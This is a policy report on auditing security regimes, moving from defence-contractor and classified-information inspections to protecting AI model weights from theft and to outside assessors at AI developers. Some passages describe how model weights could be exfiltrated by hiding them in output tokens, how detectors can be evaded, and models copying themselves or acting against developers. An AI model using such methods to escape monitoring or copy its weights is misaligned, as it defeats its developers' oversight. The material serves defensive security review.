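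According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the department expected 35% of its contractors to need a hired assessor for level 2 and only 2% to be able to rate themselves at that level. Assessments were to take place every three years. Contractors would have paid their assessors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but an accreditation body decides which firms may do the work.

HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) recounts that the department introduced the scheme in 2020 with five levels, cut them to three in 2021, and began to phase in the requirements only in late 2025. The first phase required self-assessments. The second was to make hired assessors compulsory for many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July, citing the cost to small businesses.

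Contractors must still meet the same security requirements. Under the pause, however, contracts may require only self-assessments, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026), though the government will carry out some assessments of its own. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the scheme should rely less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

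Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, testified at the hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to reach level 2, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. Companies handling this information already had to meet the requirements, so part of what he described as the cost of certification pays for security that his contracts may have required all along.

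Other witnesses complained that government offices mark too much information as controlled, or mark it so unclearly that companies have to protect a whole package of drawings because of a few details. Under any scheme that chooses the reviewer by sensitivity, wrong labels mean that expensive assessors go to companies that don't need them, and could miss some that do. Lattie wanted the department to fix the markings and keep the standard, which seems a better remedy than letting everyone at level 2 rate themselves.

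Many contractors are continuing despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of respondents to a Redspin survey were still working towards certification or already had it at level 2. Redspin has its own certified assessors and so has an interest in that result, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to respond. The survey also found that only 23.3% of the main contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, so some companies may still need an outside assessor to keep their customers.

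### Aiming inspections by risk

The government's inspectors of contractors with classified material also have too little time. They conduct less than 40% of required inspections, according to HSToday's *GAO*, which summarises a GAO audit. They carried out over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, so a full programme would mean more than 11,500. They need a way to choose which contractors to visit, but GAO found that their computer system lacked the analytic tools to identify risks easily.

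The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has a new method of choosing which agencies to inspect, which is meant to be systematic. The criteria include an agency's size, incidents, training, past inspections and the officials who may make original classification decisions. ISOO expects the method to make its choices more impartial and easier to justify. It has also introduced a more detailed scoring system for inspections, which should make later choices better informed.

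The method's rankings are only as reliable as its data, some of which presumably comes from the agencies being ranked. An agency that records every small incident may look riskier than one that settles them quietly, as Teixeira's supervisors did. Training totals may also be wrong even if no one lied, because in 2024 two agencies left training to their component offices and did not track it centrally.

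A partial solution is to choose some visits at random. With five visits a year, ISOO could choose four by risk and draw one at random from the agencies that scored well, so no agency could be sure of avoiding inspection by reporting good figures. Over several years, ISOO would also learn whether the agencies it rates as safe really have fewer faults. It would never find this out without random visits, although with only one a year it would learn slowly.

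### Faults that nobody corrects

Many agencies appear not to correct all the faults they find themselves. In 2015, 43.5% of agencies did not report steps to correct all the weaknesses found in their self-inspections, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. That is probably 20 agencies, since the published percentages fit a total of 46. Some may have made corrections without reporting them, but the form is partly meant to record corrections, so leaving them out suggests that some weaknesses were not corrected.

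The fault agencies most often left uncorrected was the lack of an item on classified information in staff performance reviews. A manager could fix this by adding a line to a form. Yet the number of agencies that fully complied rose only from 17 to 19 out of 46 in a year (36.96% to 41.3%). At that rate, the remaining 27 would need more than 13 years to comply.

Independent reviewers cannot make an organisation act either, unless someone gives them the power. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees and at the time ran most of the government's background checks, disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and background investigation records on about 21.5 million. Its inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in its information security in audits going back to 2007. In November 2014 his office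 recommended that OPM consider shutting down systems that were running without a valid security authorisation, but OPM kept them running.

OPM had a reason not to shut the systems down, since doing so would have interrupted services that many people relied on. A shutdown would also have come too late to save the background files, which the intruders had already copied that summer, according to a later investigation by the House Oversight Committee. The stronger criticism is that earlier audits had found the same kinds of faults year after year, and the inspector general had reported them to people with authority over the agency. He could recommend a remedy but could not order one, and nothing happened automatically when OPM failed to act.

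### Deadlines and follow-up samples

Each finding needs a deadline for correction and a consequence for missing it. Under CMMC, a level 2 contractor that falls short may work from a plan of corrections but must close the gaps within 180 days, according to *CMMC Basics*, a guide by SecurityMetrics, which sells compliance services. Level 1 contractors may not leave any gaps open. Contractors that fail to meet these requirements lose eligibility for contracts, which most companies will take more seriously than a critical letter.

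ANAO found in 2021 that three of the six Australian bodies that admitted they had not fully implemented any of the four compulsory measures had set no date for reaching the required level. Four needed to monitor their progress better. The auditors recommended that particular bodies set deadlines, and all of them agreed.

Some penalties can take effect without a senior official's decision. US rules require agencies to suspend the classifying authority of staff who miss their classification training. Only one of the agencies whose training ISOO reviewed in 2024 was actively removing people from classified systems for missing training. Staff at the others could ignore reminders and keep working, which may help explain why agencies struggle to reach full attendance.

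Organisations may also fail to carry out the corrections they plan. In November 2026 the defence contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle government allegations that included inaccurate self-assessments and a failure to carry out corrective action plans, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege any particular breach.

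The reviewer therefore has to return and check, and she should draw a new sample. If the unit with 1,000 permissions corrects the 20 faults it found and the 10 that the outsider added, it can truthfully report that it has fixed every fault on the list. But about 90 unidentified faults would remain, and checking the same 100 permissions again would find none of them.

If the unit had fixed only the listed faults, a fresh random sample of 100 permissions would contain about nine faults. If it had checked all its permissions and cut its fault rate to 1%, the sample would contain about one. The reviewer could pass the unit if she finds three faults or fewer. A unit that had fixed only the listed faults would then pass less than 2% of the time, and one that had cut its rate to 1% would fail about as rarely. She should keep the finding open until she has drawn that sample, whatever the unit reports.

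### Who sees the results

The report should go to someone who can pay for the repair or order it, and who did not cause the fault. In GovAssure, the department must share the assessor's final report with its government adviser. ISOO reports faults in classification guides to the agency's senior official, who also runs the programme that produced the guides. That official can correct a guide quickly, but has little reason to tell the agency head how bad it was. It would be safer to send the first report to the agency head as well, and to send any finding still open after its deadline to the legislature.

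Publishing results pressures organisations that would otherwise do nothing, but it may also help attackers, as the Australian Signals Directorate warned ANAO. For its 2021 audit, ANAO put less technical detail in the public report than in earlier ones and gave the full detail to the heads of the audited bodies during the audit. It still named the bodies and the broad measures they had wrongly claimed to have in place.

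This was a reasonable compromise. An attacker learns little from a report that a department has not fully restricted its administrator rights, because he would try to misuse them anyway. A list of the computers without the latest updates would help him much more. The department's head needs that list, but Parliament mostly needs to know that the department gave a wrong answer.

The agencies responsible for Australian cyber policy preferred more secrecy and did not publish individual bodies' ratings. ANAO acknowledged their security concerns, but concluded that ministers' existing means of holding bodies to account were too weak to drive improvement, and recommended that the government strengthen those means. The Attorney-General's Department, the Signals Directorate and the Department of Home Affairs each replied "Noted", although the first two had agreed, in one case only in principle, to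 the recommendations addressed to them individually.

Delaying publication could settle part of the dispute, because a weakness is much less useful to an attacker after the department has fixed it. An auditor could publish the details of each finding once she has confirmed the repair. For findings past their deadline, she could publish only their number and age, and show the details to a parliamentary committee in private. Attackers could still use those numbers to guess which department was the easiest target. But large departments can expect attacks in any case, and a minister who has to explain why findings are still open after two years has a good reason to get them fixed.

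## What a review of AI model weight security has to check

A review of AI model weight security has to find out whether someone could take the weights now, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it. A developer can't undo a theft, because the thief has a working copy and the developer has no way to get it back. Other security problems can be fixed after they are found. For example, staff can add a missing source list to a document years late, and a company can close an old account as soon as an auditor points it out.

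### How weights differ from documents

The weights of a leading model cost much more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), the report that introduced RAND's security levels, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run stolen weights, a thief would need only computers and the model's architecture, or basic design, which he might work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

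A model's weights may be worth far more than they cost to produce. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models. Much of that value presumably depends on a few models that competitors don't have.

Stealing a model's weights also leaves the original file in place, and the model keeps answering customers as usual. Someone counting the documents in an Air Force safe will notice if one is missing, but counting the copies of the weights shows only whether any have been deleted.

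Stealing a model's weights is worse than using the model without permission, because the company can't cut off a thief who runs the model on their own computers. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A company can end that kind of intrusion by closing the account.

Weights also have to be in many places at once. RAND considered five settings: training, research, use by the company's own staff, service to the public, and installation at other organisations that run the model themselves. Some of the machines may belong to a cloud provider. If one copy is poorly protected, a thief can take that one, however good the security is elsewhere.

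Weights are easier to protect than documents in two ways. Most people who use a model never need to open the file, whereas an analyst has to read a Secret report to use it. The file is also large, often a terabyte or more, so copying it takes time and uses a noticeable amount of network capacity. The techniques that make models better, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), are much harder to contain, because an employee can give them away in a short conversation.

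Markings take up much of a classified document review but hardly matter for model weights, because nobody has to decide number by number which weights are secret. The nearest equivalent is the developer's judgement of how dangerous each model is, which determines how strictly it protects the file. According to the essay, some internal versions may never be evaluated. A version without safety training could then have the same protection as an ordinary research file.

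### RAND's five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
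| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and tries to break in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | A leading outside team gets a large budget, the system's code and employee logins |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their normal operations | Testers try to extract the weights, both by hand and with software |
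| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Testers search for software flaws that nobody has yet reported |

RAND expected outside reviewers at SL2 and above, but it described the levels as a guide for security teams, not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

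In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a developer can now use proven technology to build an SL5 data centre for running trained models. Such a centre would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so it would suit national security work better than an ordinary chatbot service.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is the most useful development for reviewers. For the middle level, it sets out 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 methods of attack that organised criminals and insiders could feasibly use. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

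A fixed list of controls should help reviewers avoid the problem Australian departments had with vague ratings, because two reviewers can test the same items and compare results. But a long list tempts people to report a percentage. A company with 261 of the 262 controls could claim to be 99.6% compliant, even though the missing one might be the control that stops staff from making extra copies. RAND's 2024 report warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in protection against another, so a points system like the one the Defense Department uses for contractors would be misleading.

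The standard that MORSECORP wrongly claimed to have almost met was one part of RAND's 2024 version of SL3. A developer could honestly pass an assessment against that standard and still fall some way short of SL3.

### The list of copies

The reviewer starts with the developer's own list of copies. Each entry should give the model version, the machine that holds the copy, the team that uses it and the people who approved it. Under the 2024 version of SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people may be able to make one. The reviewer can check that every entry has an approval and every approval has an entry, as with a register of Top Secret documents.

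The two records can agree and both be incomplete. A developer may have many versions of a model that the public never sees. The essay on internal models describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and which staff use for safety tests, and models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Some of these could be more useful to a criminal than the public version.

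Anthropic's February 2026 risk report groups models together, and internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 appear to share a heading with the public model. This is reasonable in a public document, but a security reviewer needs a separate entry for each variant and each of its copies. The reviewer also needs entries for the snapshots that developers save during training, since the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

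The reviewer should interview the researchers who modify models and the engineers who set up the newest data centre. She can ask what they did the last time they needed a model on a machine that didn't have it. If they say a colleague put it in a shared folder, she has learned how models get copied in practice, which the list could not show.

She then has to search the network for unapproved copies. At SL2, RAND expects developers either to prevent such copies or to look for them regularly. The reviewer can test the developer's search by putting a dummy file, with the size and format of real weights, in a research sandbox (a closed-off area for experiments) and timing how long the security staff take to find it. She should also try to make an unapproved copy of another dummy file from an ordinary researcher's account.

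A reviewer can confirm that a listed copy is the right version by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. In a 2025 paper on internal audit at AI companies, Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar test to check that the model in public use is the one that passed its safety evaluation. But compressing the file or altering a single weight changes the hash, so a search for known hashes would miss a compressed or altered copy. The reviewer therefore also has to look for unexplained large files.

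A reviewer who read only the paperwork would find an approval for every listed copy and pass the control. She would miss any copy made without approval, because it would appear in neither the list nor the approvals.

### Data leaving the network

Because weights are so large, a limit on outgoing data can make theft very slow. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server's total output per year stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. A thief could then take at most 10 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model each year.

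The reviewer has to calculate what the limits allow in combination, because each may look safe alone. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each be allowed one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, 60 times the 1% limit.

The thief may also need to remove less data than the full file contains. RAND warns that a model can still work fairly well when each weight is reduced to 4 bits. If the developer stores weights at 16 bits, a usable copy of the one-terabyte model would take up only 250 gigabytes. Removing that much would take about 21 years through one account but five months through 50. The allowances would therefore stop one dishonest researcher but not an attacker who had taken over most of the accounts. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than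 the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) is another reason to leave a wide margin.

Next, the reviewer asks for a list of every route by which data can leave the machines that hold weights, including backups, software updates and remote repairs. She interviews the network engineers, and then any team that is exempt from the limit on outbound data. She also checks whether software or hardware enforces the limit. An administrator can raise a limit set in software, so at SL4 RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for example through cables with limited capacity. The SL4 limit applies to the total data leaving by all routes.

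Some experts told RAND that output limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. A reviewer can help settle the question at a particular company by recording how often staff reach the limit and what they do next. If staff regularly ask for exemptions, the written limit isn't the one that applies in practice.

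In the most important test, the reviewer tries to send a large file of random data out by each route and records whether the transfer stops and whether anyone calls to ask about it. Developers can do much of this themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting its research clusters off from the internet and continuously testing the barrier by having teams of its strongest models try to get through it.

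Tests like OpenAI's also cover the possibility that the model itself steals the weights. In October 2026, three US agencies listed weight copying among the channels to watch when an AI agent departs from its instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The model's answers have to leave the system because customers pay for them. An attacker who controlled the machine that writes the answers could hide small pieces of the weights in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that messages leave the machine only in answer to incoming requests. The paper combines this with verification, which means checking that the model would have produced those answers.

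*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes it more practical to check whether a model's answers are leaking its weights. Its method adds up evidence after every answer, and the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm stays below a level the developer chooses. In tests on four models, it quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Some who did know them escaped detection for at least 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. That rate is probably too slow to steal a whole model but fast enough to steal a small secret, such as an encryption key.

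A review of documents alone would establish that a limit exists and what it is, but it would not reveal a maintenance connection that bypasses the limit, or an alarm that goes to the inbox of someone who has left the organization. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident procedures. In 2017 attackers got in through a known weakness that the company had not repaired.

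### Staff access to the raw weights

People can use a model without being able to read the file that contains its weights. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND wants staff to work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, or on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in storage devices. It would let 100 people run their own code with a limit on its output, and 50 work on the isolated network. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

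The access list for model weights can be much too short. An engineer who can change the program that reads the weights can make it do something else with them, and an administrator who can add names to the list can add themselves. Besides counting the names on the access list, the reviewer should make a second list of every person and program account that could reach the weights without anyone else's agreement, including the cloud provider's technicians.

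The reviewer should interview the researchers who study how models work internally. RAND noted in 2024 that much of the popular software for this research, and for finding bugs, gives users full access to the weights and so would not meet SL3. If the policy forbids raw access and these researchers use such software every day, they either have an exemption or are breaking the rule. The reviewer should also ask the engineers on night duty what they do when the system fails and the person who must approve their access is asleep.

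For the test, the reviewer takes an ordinary employee's login, as RAND's outside team would, and tries to read a single weight. If that works, she has a serious finding, because someone could run the same code repeatedly until he had all the weights. She also tries to change sensitive code without a second person's approval. RAND mentions two ways around that rule: a "force submit" option in the software and direct access to the files. A reviewer who only read the policy requiring two people to approve every change might never learn that the option existed.

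RAND's table of controls for model weights includes encrypting them and restricting them to authorised staff. Encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but a machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so encryption does little against someone who controls the machine. At SL4, RAND wants developers to keep the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware. The experts overwhelmingly supported this approach but considered it immature in 2024.

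### What to sample and what to check in full

Sampling works well for access permissions, accounts and computer settings. A developer may have many thousands of them, and a faulty one is a weakness that attackers may not have used yet. Knowing how common the faults are is therefore useful even if the sample misses most of them.

A review has to check every transfer of the weights themselves. A single unapproved transfer can expose the entire model, and a sample would probably miss it. Authorised copies of a full set of weights should be rare enough for a person to match each one with its approval.

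There is far too much ordinary outgoing traffic for people to read, so software has to check all of it. RAND's SL3 combines automatic detection of unusual activity with people reading a sample. At SL4, the software must raise an alert for any communication it does not recognise as one of a few well-understood types.

Gomez and colleagues discuss this kind of continuous auditing and mention the objection that someone then has to audit the software. The reviewer can do this by sending dummy transfers. If she sends 60 and the software catches them all, it could still be missing up to about 5% of transfers like those, and a larger share of any kind she didn't try. She should vary the transfers' size, time and route, and ask an outside specialist to design some of them.

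All these checks depend on logs, which are unreliable if the people under review can change them. At SL2, RAND recommends a system that lets staff add entries but not edit them. At SL4, it recommends sending the logs over a one-way link to a separate network. These measures stop an intruder from deleting evidence of the intrusion, but if the team that runs the model also runs the log system, its administrators could turn off recording for an hour or delete old entries sooner than they should.

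Internal audit or a central security office should hold the logs, without being able to delete them. An outside firm could also keep a hash of each day's log, which would let a later reviewer detect changes without showing the firm the contents. The unit holding the logs has to keep them for longer than the gap between reviews, because a yearly reviewer who finds only 90 days of entries cannot check the other nine months. The reviewer should also test the logging by doing something that ought to leave an entry and checking that it appears.

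### In-house, shared and outsourced audit

Many of these tests need someone who is on the premises often and does not work for the team that runs the models. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit for this and compare three ways to staff it. The developer can employ the auditors, hire a firm to do all the work, or split the work between its own auditors and outside specialists. The researchers rated these options using their own judgement, drawing mostly on professional standards and other industries, because AI developers have little experience of internal audit.

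| | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Knows how safeguards work in practice but may lack audit experience | Adds specialists, for example in cyber security | Strong on standard computer and management controls, weaker on the developer's own technology |
| Frequency | Can follow repairs continuously and change priorities quickly | Regular work by staff, with occasional intensive reviews by specialists | Quick to set up, but repeated tendering takes time |
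| Access | Information stays inside the company | The most sensitive material can stay with the company's own auditors | Needs the widest sharing, or a narrower audit |
| Main weakness | Outsiders may not trust the result | Responsibilities can become unclear | The firm may also want to sell the developer other services |

An audit could cover the model's behaviour, the systems around the model and the way the company makes decisions. Weight security mostly concerns the systems. This makes reviews easier to staff, because ordinary computer auditors already have many of the necessary skills. Their findings also go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's abilities.

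Findings about weights can go out of date quickly. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, but the researchers cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Three new models could therefore appear between audits, each with its own copies, variants and access list. A sensible timetable would combine continuous checks on transfers and outgoing data with a yearly audit of the whole system and a short extra review after any serious incident or move to a new data centre. The researchers estimate that a short review takes six to eight weeks, which is too long to stop a theft, but the review could still show what made the theft possible. An outside firm could do the yearly audit, but the continuous checks would be difficult without permanent staff.

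The researchers favour the shared arrangement for access, partly because outsiders can rely on answers that the company's own auditors have checked. They cite METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, in which METR worked mostly from the company's responses to detailed assumptions and didn't inspect the most sensitive evidence. This may be adequate for judging an argument about risk, but it is a poor model for weight security because it would bring back the review of documents, and the reviewer needs to see whether the dummy file leaves the building.

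A security reviewer rarely needs to see the weights. The researchers' highest tier of access would let technical reviewers examine them in a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which nothing can be exported. For a security review, the hashes, logs, settings and dummy files will usually be enough. Although those are sensitive too, a company can change its settings after a leak but can't take back leaked weights.

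RAND's stricter levels make outside review harder. SL4 bars third parties from accessing the weights or the protected machines that hold them. An outside firm could still attack the system remotely and read exported logs, but the developer's staff would have to run any test inside. The developer's own auditors could watch those tests if they had not recently helped build the controls. Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone who moves from a technical team audits their old work. A developer with few people who understand these systems may find that rule hard to follow.

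## Who checks the security of model weights at AI developers

The leading AI developers mostly check the security of their model weights themselves, with some help from assessors they hire. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside researchers more access to their systems than before, but mainly to study how their models behave. No outsider appears to have published findings on whether someone could steal the weights of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

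### What the companies claim

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and EU rules, lists the company's protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It runs models in closed environments and restricts outgoing connections by default. It also screens staff and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity.

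Several of these measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3, but OpenAI gives no quantities, such as how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can access them, or how much data a researcher may take out in a month. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how long a dishonest employee would need to steal a model. Exact numbers might help an attacker, but OpenAI could name the RAND level it believes it meets without revealing much.

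OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework, which the company must assess at least once a year. Important changes go to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The framework mentions internal assessments of security controls but does not specify who conducts them or whether those people also run the controls.

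Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that doubts how independently the non-profit oversees the company. The reasons for the delays are not public, so the testimony does not show whether the committee has looked closely at weight security.

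According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now requires its security to protect against insiders. The company also recommends that the whole industry guard against every insider, including chief executives, and refers to RAND's SL4. This recommendation is sensible, since a security team would find a chief executive the hardest person to refuse.

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. In the August 2026 report, it acknowledged that after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). An outside reviewer would want to start with those clusters. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

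The other three companies have published goals for weight security but little about how they test it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, with stricter levels for models that could automate AI research. In 2025 xAI said it aimed to stop motivated thieves who were not working for a state. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect them from theft as far as was feasible and commercially practicable. Theft is no longer a concern for the many Meta models whose weights the company has released to the public.

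### What a certificate covers

OpenAI writes that independent assessments validate its security, and lists SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification, red teaming and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). In a Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether controls worked over a period of months, which is better than checking them on a single day. But the auditor tests the system and controls that the company itself describes. SOC 2 does not require limits on copies of weights or on outgoing data, so a company without either could still receive a good report.

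An ISO 27001 assessor mainly examines whether a company has a sound method for finding and managing its security risks. OpenAI's security programme covers model weights, so its assessors may well have tested some of the controls that protect them. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because companies normally show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

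The penetration tests could come closest to a review of weight protection if OpenAI told the testers to try to reach the weights. The framework does not list the tests' targets or results. It would help if OpenAI published one sentence for each test, naming the target and stating whether the testers reached it. OpenAI could wait to publish until it had fixed any flaw the testers used.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

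In September 2026 OpenAI published what it wants outside assessors to do. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the plan depends on two terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and must include its assumptions and any remaining risk.

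OpenAI named four areas for assessors to examine: its safety cases, its safeguards against misuse, its tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and serious incidents in which a model went wrong. Weight security is not one of them. The closest proposal is to test how AI agents interact with access controls, closed environments and detection systems. Such tests might show whether a model could get its own weights out, but not whether an engineer could.

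A Russian news article, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), lists the accompanying principles. Assessors should be independent and expert, agree the scope of their work in advance, explain their methods and protect confidential information. Their access should be proportionate and take account of intellectual property. OpenAI also wants practical recommendations and responsible publication. Constantin reports that responsible publication would include time to fix faults and a right to request redactions.

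Weight security would fit this scheme well. An assessor could take a specific claim, such as "No single employee can copy the weights of our best model", and test it with a dummy file in an afternoon. Assessors are already trying to examine claims that a model is not deceiving anyone, which are much harder to test.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the subject as "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". Alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic had announced arrangements with outside evaluators in September and October. The table compares the main assignments.

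| Outsider | Company | Main task | Is weight security included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | No |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | No |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | No |
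| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Possibly, but not named as a task |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | No |

Some of this work could help to protect weights indirectly. Apollo will look for signs that models tried to undermine their controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, and a model copying itself out of the company's systems would be an extreme case. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a project of six people over four months, none of whom has the task of finding out how many copies of the weights exist.

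Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research group, is taking no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve participating staff and decides whether to grant their requests for extra access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but it must send OpenAI a copy first and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version.

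Transluce does well on who pays for the review and fairly well on who reads it. It is weakest on who appoints the reviewers, because OpenAI can veto staff and could use that power to turn away an awkward assessor. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

The restriction on publishing about unreleased models would matter more in a security review, because an assessor might have to leave out the worst fault she found.

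Critics have focused on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could speak to.

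OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Assessors can also ask OpenAI to formally confirm what staff tell them informally. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo cannot publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused.

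These limits would seriously weaken a review of weight security. A researcher who once put a model in a shared folder is unlikely to admit it if the company has picked her for the interview and will be asked to confirm what she said. Internal messages might show that she did it without an interview, because someone presumably had to tell a colleague where the file was.

### METR inside Anthropic

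Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, desks and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

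METR may write about incidents and safety practices, so it could presumably look at weight security. It is less clear whether it will, because METR specialises in what models can do and how they behave. Anthropic could resolve this by asking METR, or a security firm working with it, to report specifically on weight security.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team does not automatically see customer data, legal advice or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Withholding it also makes sense in reviews of weight security, since the architecture would be useful to a thief who had the weights, and reviewers rarely need it to test whether the weights can be stolen.

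METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, with access to unpublished material that Anthropic supplied. It publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that an outside reviewer with access can be frank, though the review was not about the security of model weights.

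METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers, but it did not assess the security of model weights. The four competitors agreed to take part in a single assessment, and METR published the results. A similar assessment of weight protection would make the companies' security easier to compare, and it could also include xAI.

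### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's main clauses.

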